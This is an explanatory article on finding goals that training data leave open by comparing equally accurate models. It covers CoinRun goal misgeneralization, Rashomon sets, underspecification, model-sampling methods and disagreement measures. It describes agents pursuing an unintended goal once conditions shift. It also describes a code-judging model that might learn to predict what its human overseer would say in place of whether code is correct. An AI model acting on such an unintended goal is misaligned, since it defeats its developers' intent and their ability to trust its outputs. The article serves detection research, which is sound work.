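# Using disagreement among equally accurate models to detect underdetermined goals

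## How training data can leave a goal open

A machine learning system learns its behavior from examples, which rarely determine a single rule. Several rules can give identical outputs on all the training data but different outputs on new data. Some of these rules amount to goals because they describe outcomes the system's actions could serve. If two goals fit the training data equally well, the system may pursue the one its developers did not intend, and they can't tell from its training score. One way to look for this problem is to train several systems that score equally well and test whether they behave differently in unfamiliar situations.

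The usual example is CoinRun, a platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well trained agents cope with new levels. A character starts at the far left, gets past obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward only for collecting a coin at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on a version in which the coin was worth 10 and always lay against the right-hand wall. An agent that heads for the coin earns 10, but so does one that just goes right, because it runs into the coin at the wall. More levels of the same kind would not separate these two goals, which *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, treats as equivalent reward functions on such levels.

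Now alter one level. Leave the wall where it is and put the coin on a ledge halfway along. An agent with the goal "reach the coin" jumps onto the ledge, and the level ends. An agent with the goal "go right" runs past underneath, arrives at the wall and earns nothing. Both agents dodge the same enemies and clear the same gaps, so the difference is not one of skill. The altered level is a distinguishing input, one on which two candidate goals call for different behavior. (When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, their agents mostly ignored it.)

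The reward in this game was correct throughout. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) therefore uses the coin example to distinguish goal misgeneralization, in which a model draws the wrong general lesson from its training, from goal misspecification, in which developers give it a faulty goal. Langosco and colleagues point out a third candidate goal, since an agent heading for a tall, left-facing wall would also look the same in training. Nobody can list all the candidate goals in advance, which is much of the appeal of comparing trained models instead.

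### Equal fit, stated exactly

A *model* is a function that turns an input into an output, such as a photograph into a label or the current game screen into a move. An agent's model is called its *policy*. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, to lower the *loss*, a score that rises with the model's errors. A model can get a low loss by memorizing the training data, so developers also measure *held-out accuracy*, its accuracy on unseen examples from the same source.

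A *seed* is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Training with the same code and data but a new seed produces a different model, and several models trained this way form an *ensemble*. "Go right" is a *shortcut*, a rule that works on the training data but isn't the intended one. Held-out accuracy can't reveal this shortcut because the coin is also on the right in the held-out levels. Moving the coin creates a *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it meets later.

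What "fits equally well" means needs a definition, and the Rashomon set supplies one:

$$R(\varepsilon) = \{\, f \in F : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

$F$ is the class of models under consideration, for instance every setting of the weights of one neural network. $L(f)$ is the loss of a model $f$, and $f^*$ is the model in the class with the lowest loss. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is how far a model's loss may exceed that of $f^*$ while the model still counts as good. If $f^*$ has a loss of 0.10 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the set contains every model in $F$ with a loss of at most 0.11. *Can we Agree?* (2023) gives the definition in this form. *Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) instead sets a fixed maximum loss, which leaves the set empty if the maximum is too low. With the formula above, the set always contains $f^*$.

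For the coin game, let the loss be 10 minus the average reward per level. A perfect coin-seeker and a perfect right-goer both have a loss of 0, so they belong to the set even at $\varepsilon = 0$. If 2 levels in every 100 had the coin somewhere else, the right-goer would lose up to 10 points on each, or up to 0.2 per level on average. A tolerance of 0.5 would still include it, but a tolerance of 0.1 might not. A large $\varepsilon$ can therefore make a goal look open when the data contain evidence against it. That evidence may be enough to change what an agent learns, since Langosco and colleagues greatly improved their agents' behavior by placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels.

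*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition for goals that parallels the Rashomon set for models. A training environment is ambiguous between the goal $U$ that training rewards and a rival goal $\tilde{U}$ if, under every condition that occurs in training, the two goals have exactly the same optimal policies. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the goals also diverge badly under some other condition, a training procedure that may return any fully competent agent may return one that pursues $\tilde{U}$ once conditions change. This is because an agent that optimizes $\tilde{U}$ everywhere is also optimal for $U$ throughout training, so the procedure can return it.

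The theorem depends heavily on the premise that the procedure may return *any* competent agent. Real procedures favor some rules over others that fit just as well, a tendency researchers call inductive bias. The theorem proves that the outcome is possible but doesn't estimate how often it occurs.

### From the Rashomon effect to underspecification

The term "Rashomon effect" comes from statistics. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, took it from the Japanese film in which four people testify to the same facts but tell very different stories about them. His simplest example is a linear regression that predicts an outcome from 5 of 30 possible variables. There are about 140,000 such subsets, and many of them usually come within 1% of the lowest error. Breiman illustrated how much they can differ with three equations that together use 14 different variables, only one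 of which appears twice. An analyst who wanted to know which variables matter would get three different answers, with errors too similar to choose between them. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data, with new random starting weights each time, and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

Breiman meant this as an argument against reading too much into a model that fits. As Rudin (2025) later put it in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, data modelers "would not be able to determine which model generated the data". In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) defined the Rashomon set using a reference model chosen in advance in place of the $f^*$ in the formula above. They asked how much, and how little, a good model can rely on a given variable. They also distinguished the set based on expected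 loss over the whole population from the set based on loss on the data in hand. In practice, researchers have only the second set, which they use as an estimate of the first.

*Underspecification* is the name that D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave to the problem in working machine learning systems. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models with equivalent held-out performance, and the trouble starts when those models behave differently elsewhere. Their simplest case is an epidemic. Let $\beta$ be the rate of transmission, $D$ the average time a person stays infectious, $N$ the population, $S$ the number still susceptible and $I$ the number infected. Then

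$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\,\frac{I}{N}\,S - \frac{I}{D}.$$

Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, so $S/N$ is close to 1 and the right-hand side becomes $(\beta - 1/D)\,I$. Infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early case counts determine only that difference.

Setting $\beta = 0.3$ per day and $D = 10$ days gives the same growth rate, 0.2 per day, and the same early curve as setting $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$. But about 30% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic, and under 5% at the peak of the second. D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model by gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, and obtained forecasts whose peaks differed by orders of magnitude depending on the arbitrary starting value of $D$. Using *stress tests*, which are evaluations on inputs built to show which rule a model follows, they also found this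 sensitivity to arbitrary choices in image classifiers, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. In *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021), D'Amour reports noticing only afterwards that Breiman's work with 100 small networks was a small version of the same experiment.

Researchers now often use the term "multiplicity", as *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) does in its review of the field. Laberge and colleagues treat multiplicity, Rashomon sets and underspecification as names for the same observation, but distinguishing the last two is useful for detecting goals. The Rashomon set depends on the data, the class of models and the tolerance, whereas underspecification is a property of a training procedure. A Rashomon set can be enormous even when repeated runs of the procedure return models from only a small part of it.

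### What a disagreement proves

Suppose that models A and B both belong to the Rashomon set, and that at some point in a new level A jumps while B runs on. Since both fit the data, fitting the data requires neither jumping nor running on at that point. One such pair is enough to show this, even if fifty other models also jump.

The conclusion we can draw from a disagreement between A and B depends on how they were trained. If they come from the same training procedure with different random seeds, then the data and the procedure together left the behavior to chance. If they have different architectures, the data left it open, but each architecture may still consistently produce its own behavior. *Detecting Underspecification with Local Ensembles* (2019) likewise defines a prediction as underdetermined when many different predictions are equally consistent with the training data, the architecture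 and the loss function. The disagreement doesn't show which model is better, and both may be wrong.

Agreement among models supports a much weaker conclusion than disagreement does. Ten models that all keep running at the same point may do so because the data rule out jumping, or because every training run has the same inductive bias. Shared bias explains the CoinRun result, where the agents' misdirected behavior was consistent across seeds even though "reach the coin" fitted the training levels perfectly. *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models* (2019) shows the same effect on a two-dimensional toy problem. Retraining from new random starts gave essentially identical models, but a method that trains models to differ found others with meaningfully different boundaries between the classes.

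Disagreement is easier to establish than agreement, partly as a matter of logic. A single pair of good models that differ on an input shows that good models can disagree there, but showing that they all agree means ruling out every such pair, and nobody can list all the good models for a large network. D'Amour and colleagues accordingly call an ensemble of retrained models a "conservative indicator" of what the procedure leaves open, and Laberge and colleagues warn that such ensembles may underestimate it.

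### Labels, mechanisms and goals

Equally accurate models can differ in the label they give an input, the internal mechanism that produces the label, or the goal their behavior serves. A difference between them therefore does not by itself show that the training data left the goal open.

Much disagreement over labels is just noise. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, compared seven kinds of model on a dataset of loan applicants, where the task is to predict who will default. Test accuracy ran from 69.7% to 73.8%, so even the best model was wrong about more than a quarter of the applicants. The paper explains that random variation in outcomes enlarges the Rashomon set, the set of models that are about equally accurate. Two models from this set may well disagree about a borderline applicant because they draw the line in slightly different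 places, even though both are still predicting who will default.

Two models trained on the loan data, with accuracies within a percentage point of each other, also differed in how much they relied on a measure of revolving-credit burden. One way to measure a model's reliance on a variable is to scramble that variable and see how much the loss rises. Scrambling the credit measure raised the loss of a logistic regression by 23% but left the loss of a two-layer additive model unchanged. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) distinguish between the number of good models, differences in their predictions, and differences in the evidence behind identical predictions. They trained pools of 100 networks, varying one source of randomness at a time. New starting weights often produced fewer near-optimal models than a new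 data order did, but more disagreement among them. The size of a Rashomon set is therefore a poor guide to how open the behavior is.

Two agents can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms. One coin-seeking agent might recognize the coin by its yellow color and another by its round outline, and they would behave the same way on ordinary levels. If a level had a gray coin in one corner and a yellow square in another, the first agent would go to the square and the second to the coin, and an observer might describe them as having different goals.

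Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, use a behavioral standard: a model's behavior is consistent with a goal in some setting if one can view it as performing that task well there. The model need not represent the goal internally or desire it, and its behavior can be consistent with several goals at once. The standard also ignores differences between goals that could never affect behavior. For example, an agent with a reward of 20 for each coin should act exactly like one with a reward of 10. Langosco and colleagues, following earlier work on inferring rewards from behavior, distinguish such rescalings from rewards that call for different actions in some situation. Behavioral tests can detect that a goal has been left open only when the possible rewards differ in this second way.

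*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) shows that agents can develop consistent preferences between goals that training left open. Brown and Young trained maze agents to reach an object with a particular color and shape, such as a red cross, then placed them in mazes with two objects. Nothing in training had constrained the choice between them. Yet when Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape generally influenced the choice more than color did. Color mattered more in a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. In both experiments, an agent could earn full reward during training by following either color or shape,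 so something other than the reward must have determined which one it followed.

Disagreement between models indicates different goals when it follows a regular pattern and the models remain competent. Friedl and colleagues describe a model that learns to judge whether code is correct from a human engineer's accurate labels. It might learn to predict whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. If two models learned these different goals, a conflict over any one program would look like ordinary disagreement over a label. But their conflicts would be concentrated in programs with bugs too subtle for the engineer to catch, a pattern explained by the difference in goals but not by noise. The models must also remain competent because failures can produce disagreement too. When Shah and colleagues turned an agent's view of its world upside down, it got stuck near the top of the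 map. Two agents stuck in different corners would disagree at almost every step without pursuing different goals.

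## Collecting models that fit the data equally well

Before comparing good models, developers have to choose a model class $F$, which determines which models are eligible, and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, which determines how good a model must be to count. A poor choice of either can create a disagreement or hide one.

### The model class and the tolerance

A narrow class can rule out an alternative in advance. If every network in the class receives CoinRun's images in grayscale, no two of them can differ in how they respond to the coin's color. A wide class may include different kinds of model. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) used US census answers to predict whether a person has a job. Their best accuracy was 79.3% with boosted trees (which add up the outputs of many small decision trees), 79.0%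 with small neural networks and 77.6% with single decision trees. A tolerance of two percentage points would include the best model of each kind, but a tolerance of one point would exclude the best single tree.

If the tolerance is too large, the set includes many models that are just worse. A model that is right on 90% of inputs and one that is right on 80% must disagree on at least 10% of them. Frohnapfel and colleagues allowed a gap of ten percentage points in their main census experiment, so a tree with 67.6% accuracy counted as comparable to the best one, although always guessing the more common answer would score 53.1%. Some of the conflicts they counted may come from these weaker trees.

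A tolerance that is too small excludes real alternatives, partly because measured accuracy depends on chance. For example, two models may be equally accurate in the long run, with one right and the other wrong on 5% of inputs. On a test set of 1,000 inputs, the gap between their measured accuracies has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.05/1000}$, or about 0.7 percentage points. A tolerance of 0.1 points would usually exclude one of them by chance.

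Nguyen, Hoffman and McCormick (2025), in *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning*, describe the same trade-off in a method that uses disagreement among good models to choose which examples people should label next. If $\varepsilon$ is too small, the models are nearly identical, and if it is too large, poor models obscure the useful disagreements. On survey data about coupons for bars, test accuracy peaked at $\varepsilon = 0.016$, so they used that value. When labeled data are scarce, they advise choosing a slightly larger value than the data suggest. However, they chose $\varepsilon$ to maximize the accuracy of the models' combined vote, and the best value for that may not be the best for finding alternative goals.

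Values of $\varepsilon$ from different papers are often not comparable, because some authors add $\varepsilon$ to the lowest loss and others multiply the lowest loss by $1 + \varepsilon$. With a lowest loss of 0.20 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, adding gives a loss limit of 0.30 and multiplying gives 0.22.

Repeating the analysis at several tolerances is a sensible precaution. Apicella and colleagues used ten values from 0.001 to 0.03. Disagreement that appears only at the loosest tolerances probably comes from worse models. The right range depends on the task. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, nearly all of their 100 networks qualified even at small tolerances.

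### Listing every good tree

For one family of models, a computer can list the whole Rashomon set. A decision tree sends each input through a series of yes-or-no questions until it reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, introduced TreeFARMS, an algorithm that finds every good tree under a penalty on the number of leaves. It gives each tree $t$ the score

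$$\mathrm{Obj}(t) = \ell(t) + \lambda H_t,$$

where $\ell(t)$ is the share of training examples the tree gets wrong, $H_t$ is its number of leaves and $\lambda$ is the penalty per leaf. A tree belongs to the set if its score is at most $1 + \varepsilon$ times the best score.

TreeFARMS first finds the best tree with an existing algorithm, which sets the threshold. It then builds trees one question at a time. For each unfinished tree, it calculates the lowest score any completed version could have, assuming that the unfinished branches make only unavoidable errors, such as those on identical inputs with different labels. If this score is over the threshold, the algorithm discards the unfinished tree and every tree that could grow from it.

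Suppose the best score is 0.20, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\lambda$ is 0.01, so the threshold is 0.22. An unfinished tree has five leaves, and the leaves that are already final misclassify 18% of the data. Any tree grown from it must score at least 0.18 + 0.05 = 0.23, so the algorithm can skip all of them. At the end, the algorithm joins the surviving branches into complete trees, storing branches with equal scores together to save memory.

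This pruning makes an enormous search manageable. Even with only ten yes-or-no features and at most four levels of questions, there are more than $9 \times 10^{20}$ trees. On Monk2, a small benchmark dataset, TreeFARMS found about $10^8$ good trees in 46 seconds, while a Bayesian method that samples trees found 488 distinct ones in the same time. A set can still be too large to fit in memory. For COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants used to predict reoffending, Xin and colleagues report a set of $10^{12}$ trees at a tolerance of 15% and a low leaf penalty. In such cases, users can draw random trees from the set.

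TreeFARMS finds every tree within its class and tolerance. But it doesn't cover neural networks, and its leaf penalty excludes large trees whose extra leaves add too little accuracy. The number of trees also overstates the variety of the set, because trees that apply the same tests in a different order can classify every input identically. Nguyen and colleagues found that raising the tolerance greatly increased the number of trees, while the number of distinct classification patterns stayed fairly stable.

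### Sampling good networks

With neural networks, researchers can collect only a sample of the models that fit equally well. Usually they retrain a network with new seeds, measure each model's loss and discard those whose loss exceeds the tolerance. A sample of 50 requires at least 50 training runs. Retraining also misses good models that the training procedure rarely or never reaches. In *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation*, Hsu, Li and colleagues (2024) found almost no conflicting predictions among retrained networks on a bank marketing dataset and a mammography dataset, even though other networks with similarly low loss did conflict.

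Hsu and colleagues found those other networks with *dropout*, a technique that normally switches off random parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting. They apply it after training instead. Starting from one trained network, they multiply its weights by random numbers, which gives a new network at almost no cost, and check whether the loss is still within the tolerance. In the simplest version, each random number is 0 with probability $p$ and 1 otherwise. For a linear model, the expected increase in squared error is

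$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta L] = p(1-p)\sum_j w_j^2 \sum_i x_{ij}^2,$$

where $w_j$ is the weight on feature $j$ and $x_{ij}$ is the value of that feature in example $i$. The comparison is with a model whose weights have all shrunk by the factor $1-p$, which is their average under dropout. For small $p$, the increase is roughly proportional to $p$, so a developer can keep most of the new models within the tolerance by keeping $p$ low.

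In experiments on six tabular datasets, the new networks' accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original network's. Producing each new network was 29 to 306 times faster than retraining, and the new networks usually disagreed with each other more than retrained networks with similar loss did.

Dropout produces every model in the collection from the same network. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that, for very large model classes, the method may find only models similar to the starting network and do worse than retraining. They suggest retraining a few networks and applying dropout to each. This limitation is serious for detecting goals, because randomly disabling parts of an agent that runs right will probably produce more agents that run right, some of them clumsier, and is unlikely to produce one that seeks the coin.

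Large dropout collections can also make random flips look like widespread disagreement. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) studied networks trained to copy another network's answers. They drew 5,000 dropout versions of each copy at each dropout rate. One task was to predict whether a person had moved house in the past year. At dropout rates of up to 3%, between 40% and 100% of people received a conflicting prediction from at least one version. Yet even the version that differed most from the copy gave a different prediction for almost nobody.

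Simple arithmetic can explain this result. If each of 5,000 models independently flips each prediction with a probability of 0.1%, more than 99% of people will get at least one conflicting prediction. Raising the dropout rate also has a drawback, since agreement with the original network declined visibly as the rate rose on an income prediction task.

A more targeted method, *adversarial weight perturbation*, searches for disagreement on a chosen input. It starts with a trained network and adjusts the weights to push the prediction for that input toward another class, stopping before the loss exceeds the tolerance. The procedure then repeats for the other classes and inputs. In the comparison by Hsu and colleagues, this method found the most disagreement but took 1,100 to 5,300 times as long per model as dropout. It also starts from one trained network, so it can miss good models whose weights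 are far from that network's.

A successful perturbation is weak evidence of a second goal, since the new weights may change little besides that one answer. Training losses that reward disagreement similarly push models toward different answers, but across many inputs at once.

### Scoring inputs with a local ensemble

*Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles* (Madras, Atwood and D'Amour, 2019) estimates how much good models would disagree on an input from a single trained model, without collecting others. It looks for small changes to the model's weights that barely affect the training loss. If such a change would alter the prediction on a new input, the training data don't determine that prediction.

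A very simple agent might decide whether to go right by calculating $w_1 a + w_2 b$, where $a$ is 1 if the coin is to the right and −1 if it is to the left, and $b$ is defined the same way for the wall. In training, the coin and the wall are always to the right and the correct output is 1, so the loss is $(w_1 + w_2 - 1)^2$. Any weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. Raising $w_1$ while lowering $w_2$ by the same amount leaves the loss at 0, so this is a *flat* direction.

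The gradient of the output, which measures how the output changes with each weight, is $(a, b)$. The component of this gradient along the flat direction has length $|a - b|/\sqrt{2}$. This length is 0 in an ordinary level. If the coin is to the left and the wall to the right, it is about 1.41, which correctly identifies a level where the training data don't determine the output.

A real network has far more weights, and the method finds the steep directions first. They are the leading eigenvectors of the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the training loss curves around the trained weights. With the $m$ steepest directions as the columns of a matrix $U$, the score of a new input $x'$ is

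$$\mathcal{E}_m(x') = \left\| (I - UU^\top)\, g(x') \right\|,$$

where $g(x')$ is the gradient of the prediction with respect to the weights. Multiplying by $I - UU^\top$ removes the part of the gradient that lies along the steep directions. Madras and colleagues prove that, for small random changes along the remaining directions, the score is proportional to the standard deviation of the prediction.

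After finding the steep directions once, a developer needs only one gradient and one projection for each new input. The main limitation is memory, since storing 100 directions for a network with a billion weights would take 400 gigabytes at four bytes per number. If $m$ is too small, steep directions remain and the score is too high, while if $m$ is too large, the projection removes some of the flat directions and the score can miss predictions that the data don't determine.

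The method covers only models close to the trained model, so it can't detect a good model with very different weights. The nearby models were still informative on small tabular problems. Madras and colleagues trained 20 networks with different seeds on each of four datasets and found correlations of 0.50 to 0.87 between the method's scores and how much the networks' predictions varied.

### What to vary between training runs

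A new seed can change the starting weights, the data order and the dropout pattern. In experiments by Apicella and colleagues, varying all three together usually gave about as much disagreement as varying the starting weights alone. The difference between these sources of disagreement was clear on tabular data but much smaller on images.

For language models, the stage at which the seed changes also matters. These models first go through *pretraining* on a large body of text and then *fine-tuning* on a narrower task. Fine-tuning one pretrained model ten times takes much less compute than pretraining ten models, but all ten fine-tuned models share whatever the original model learned in pretraining.

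Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, measured how the pretraining seed affects generalization after fine-tuning. They pretrained 278 small language models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, changing only the seed from model to model. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate the angle between two lines connecting cities. Each fine-tuning example used four cities, either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the test questions mixed the two groups.

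Accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%, although the models' final pretraining losses were within a 5% band. When Yang and Park matched the losses more closely, by fine-tuning 266 of the models from the point where each had reached nearly the same held-out loss, accuracy still ranged from 8% to 45%. Accuracy on unseen questions of the familiar kind did little to predict failure on the mixed ones, since its median was 89% and many models that scored well still failed.

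The pretraining seed affected accuracy on mixed questions much more than the fine-tuning seed did. It accounted for about 74% of the variance in a random sample of 43 pretrained models, each fine-tuned with ten seeds. Yang and Park then paired the starting weights from each of ten runs with the data order from every run. Neither the starting weights nor the data order of a successful run reliably led to success in other pairings, so an ensemble should vary both.

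They found a similar spread in Pythia, a family of public language models that includes ten pretraining runs at each of two sizes, 160 million and 410 million parameters (adjustable weights). The fine-tuning data described a fictional world in which people live in cities and cities belong to countries. The models learned these separate facts about all 400 people, but saw the *two-hop* question, "in which country does X live?", for only 240 of them. On the other 160 people, where chance accuracy was 5%, the ten smaller models scored between 21% and 32%, and the ten larger ones between 30% and 54%.

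Yang and Park matched pretraining loss in the city experiments but don't report doing so for the Pythia runs, so some of the Pythia models may have been better to begin with. The ranges also come from a single fine-tuning seed, although two of the larger models got similar averages when Yang and Park repeated the fine-tuning with four seeds.

More importantly, these tests measure skill rather than goals. A two-hop question has one correct answer, and a model that gets it wrong has failed to combine two facts. Still, the spread is a good reason to build an ensemble from models with different pretraining seeds, as researchers have done with reward models based on the language model T5.

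Developers can also vary the data sample, commonly by *bootstrapping*, which draws examples at random from the training set and allows repeats. Frohnapfel and colleagues tested it on artificial data in which half the points lay in a region where both labels were equally common. When they trained 10,000 decision trees on the same data, the trees agreed far too often in this region. With bootstrapping, a set of only 200 trees came close to the true level of disagreement.

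But the conflict in that experiment came from random labels, which is a different problem from an open goal. If the coin is against the wall in every CoinRun level, it will be against the wall in every bootstrap sample too. Bootstrapping can help when a few levels separate the goals. If 2 levels out of 100 have a displaced coin, about 13% of bootstrap samples of 100 levels will contain neither, and agents trained on those samples may learn to run right. However, these agents show what slightly different data would have left open. They count as good models for the original data only if they also meet the tolerance on the full set of levels.

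The models can also vary in architecture. If ten networks each have a different architecture and a different seed, there is no way to tell which difference makes them disagree. Training five seeds in each of two architectures would show whether networks disagree more across architectures than within one.

### How many models are enough

The best evidence that a small collection can be enough comes from decision trees, because TreeFARMS can find the complete set of good trees to compare it with. Frohnapfel and colleagues measured *ambiguity*, the share of people for whom at least two good models give different predictions. On COMPAS, the complete set of more than two million trees had an ambiguity of 0.52. A collection of 500 trees, trained with varied settings and bootstrapped data, reached 0.48, or 92% of that value.

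A small collection of good trees, such as five hundred out of two million, can identify most of the people whose predictions are in dispute. A person counts toward the ambiguity if any two trees disagree about them, and many of the trees left out duplicate one another's predictions. This is consistent with the finding by Xin and colleagues that ordinary sampling methods discover "at best a tiny sliver" of the good trees.

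The variety of models mattered more than their number in these experiments. In the census experiment, ambiguity leveled off early as the collection grew, but at a lower level when all the trees were trained on the same data. A plateau therefore shows only that more models *of the same kind* would reveal little more ambiguity.

A fixed number of models, whether 500 or any other, probably wouldn't do as well for large neural networks. The COMPAS trees used 12 yes-or-no features, and the best one had only three leaves, so the trees could behave differently in only a few ways. Frohnapfel and colleagues also tested small neural networks and again found more conflict when they varied the data. But no complete set of good networks exists for comparison, so nobody knows how much conflict they missed.

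Apicella and colleagues checked whether pools of 100 networks were large enough by repeatedly drawing smaller samples from them and recalculating the share of networks within the tolerance. Estimates from 10 networks typically differed from the full-pool figure by 14 percentage points, and estimates from 50 differed by about 3. They considered 100 sufficient for their experiments but not for every task or measure. The check covered how many networks were within the tolerance, not how much those networks disagreed. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, ambiguity reached about 50% and leveled off at moderate tolerances, which suggests that a fairly small group of networks already contained most of the disagreement.

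In Yang and Park's city experiments, only 15 of 278 pretrained models reached 30% accuracy on the mixed questions, so a random sample of ten would more often than not include none of them. A small ensemble could miss a rare goal in the same way. Hundreds of pretraining runs are feasible for a tiny model but not for a large one, where the number of pretraining seeds will usually be the tightest limit. More fine-tuning seeds can't make up for having few pretraining seeds if the alternatives arise in pretraining.

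## Choosing test inputs and measuring disagreement

Developers who have collected several equally accurate models still need inputs on which the models might disagree and a way to measure the disagreement. The same models can show almost no disagreement by one measure and a lot by another.

### Four measures of disagreement

Two common measures compare every model with a baseline, usually the one the developers would otherwise deploy. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, measured ambiguity against this baseline, as the share of inputs on which at least one good model contradicts it. They defined *discrepancy* as the largest share of inputs on which any single good model contradicts it. For a baseline $h_0$, a set of good models $R$ and inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$,

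$$\text{ambiguity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{h \in R} \mathbf{1}[h(x_i) \ne h_0(x_i)], \qquad \text{discrepancy} = \max_{h \in R} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[h(x_i) \ne h_0(x_i)],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The formulas differ only in the order of averaging and taking the maximum. For ambiguity, the dissenting model can change from one input to the next. For discrepancy, one model has to account for all the conflicts.

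The *disagreement rate* of two models is the share of inputs on which they give different outputs. It needs no baseline, and researchers usually average it over all pairs of models in the collection.

Suppose a baseline model and three others, A, B and C, each answer 0 or 1 on ten inputs. The baseline always answers 0. A differs from it on inputs 1 and 2, B on inputs 3 and 4, and C on inputs 2, 3 and 4.

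| Model | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Inputs 5–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At least one model differs from the baseline on each of the first four inputs out of ten, so the ambiguity is 0.4. Model C differs from the baseline most often, on three inputs, so the discrepancy is 0.3. The baseline differs from A on 2 inputs, from B on 2 and from C on 3. A and B differ on 4, A and C on 3, and B and C on 1. That makes 15 differences across six pairs, or 2.5 per pair, so the mean pairwise disagreement is 0.25.

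These three measures use only final answers. Many classifiers first calculate a probability for each class and then output the likeliest one, which can turn a tiny difference into a conflict. If one model gives a class a probability of 0.49 and another gives it 0.51, their answers to a yes-or-no question will be opposite. Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, therefore proposed a measure that uses the probabilities directly. For a single input $x$ and a finite collection of models, it is

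$$m_C(x) = 2^{C(x)}, \qquad C(x) = \max_{w}\, \min_{q} \sum_{h} w_h\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(h(x)\,\|\,q\big).$$

Here $h(x)$ is model $h$'s list of class probabilities, $q$ is a compromise list, and the weights $w_h$ add up to 1. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one list of probabilities is from another, in bits. The inner minimum finds the compromise closest to the models' outputs, and the outer maximum finds the weights for which the best compromise fits worst.

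The Rashomon capacity is 1 when all the models give identical probabilities. It equals the number of classes when each class has a model that is certain of it. Probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 give a capacity of about 1.0002, whereas 0.1 and 0.9 give about 1.44. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) uses a simpler rule, counting a conflict only if a probability differs from the baseline's by at least a chosen amount.

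| Measure | Question it answers | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | For what share of inputs does the answer depend on which good model the developers choose? | 0.4 |
| Discrepancy | What share of answers could change if they replaced the baseline with one other good model? | 0.3 |
| Mean pairwise disagreement | How often do two good models, picked at random, differ? | 0.25 |
| Rashomon capacity | How far apart are the models' probabilities on one input? | 2 on inputs 1–4 and 1 on the rest, if every model is certain |

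Ambiguity suits a developer who wants to send every disputed case to a person, because it is the share of cases that person would receive. But adding models to the collection can raise ambiguity and can never lower it. In the earlier example of 5,000 models with rare random flips, nearly everyone received a conflicting prediction, even though the mean pairwise disagreement would be only about 0.2%.

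Examining the disagreement rate for each pair of models, as well as the average, helps detect an underdetermined goal. Suppose five agents seek the coin in CoinRun and five run right. On levels with a displaced coin, agents will mostly agree with those that share their goal and disagree with the rest, so they will form two clear groups. If the ten agents instead made random mistakes, the rate would be about the same for every pair.

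### Why held-out data rarely reveal an open goal

On a yes-or-no task, two models can conflict only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate can't exceed the sum of their error rates. Marx and colleagues express this as a limit on discrepancy:

$$\text{discrepancy} \le 2e_0 + \varepsilon,$$

where $e_0$ is the baseline's error rate and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. If the baseline is wrong on 2% of inputs and the tolerance is one percentage point, no good model can contradict it on more than 5%.

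Tasks with high error rates leave more room for equally accurate models to disagree. On the COMPAS data about reoffending, Marx and colleagues found a linear model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but made a different prediction for over 17% of people. The choice among such models changed the prediction for 44% of people. However, in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied about 17,500 releases from prisons in Catalonia and found that similarly accurate models disagreed much less than a worst-case bound allowed.

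Even high disagreement on held-out data is weak evidence about the models' goals, because it occurs where models make mistakes on familiar kinds of input. Held-out data usually lacks inputs that would distinguish two goals. In CoinRun's held-out levels, for example, the coin is always in its usual place at the end of the level.

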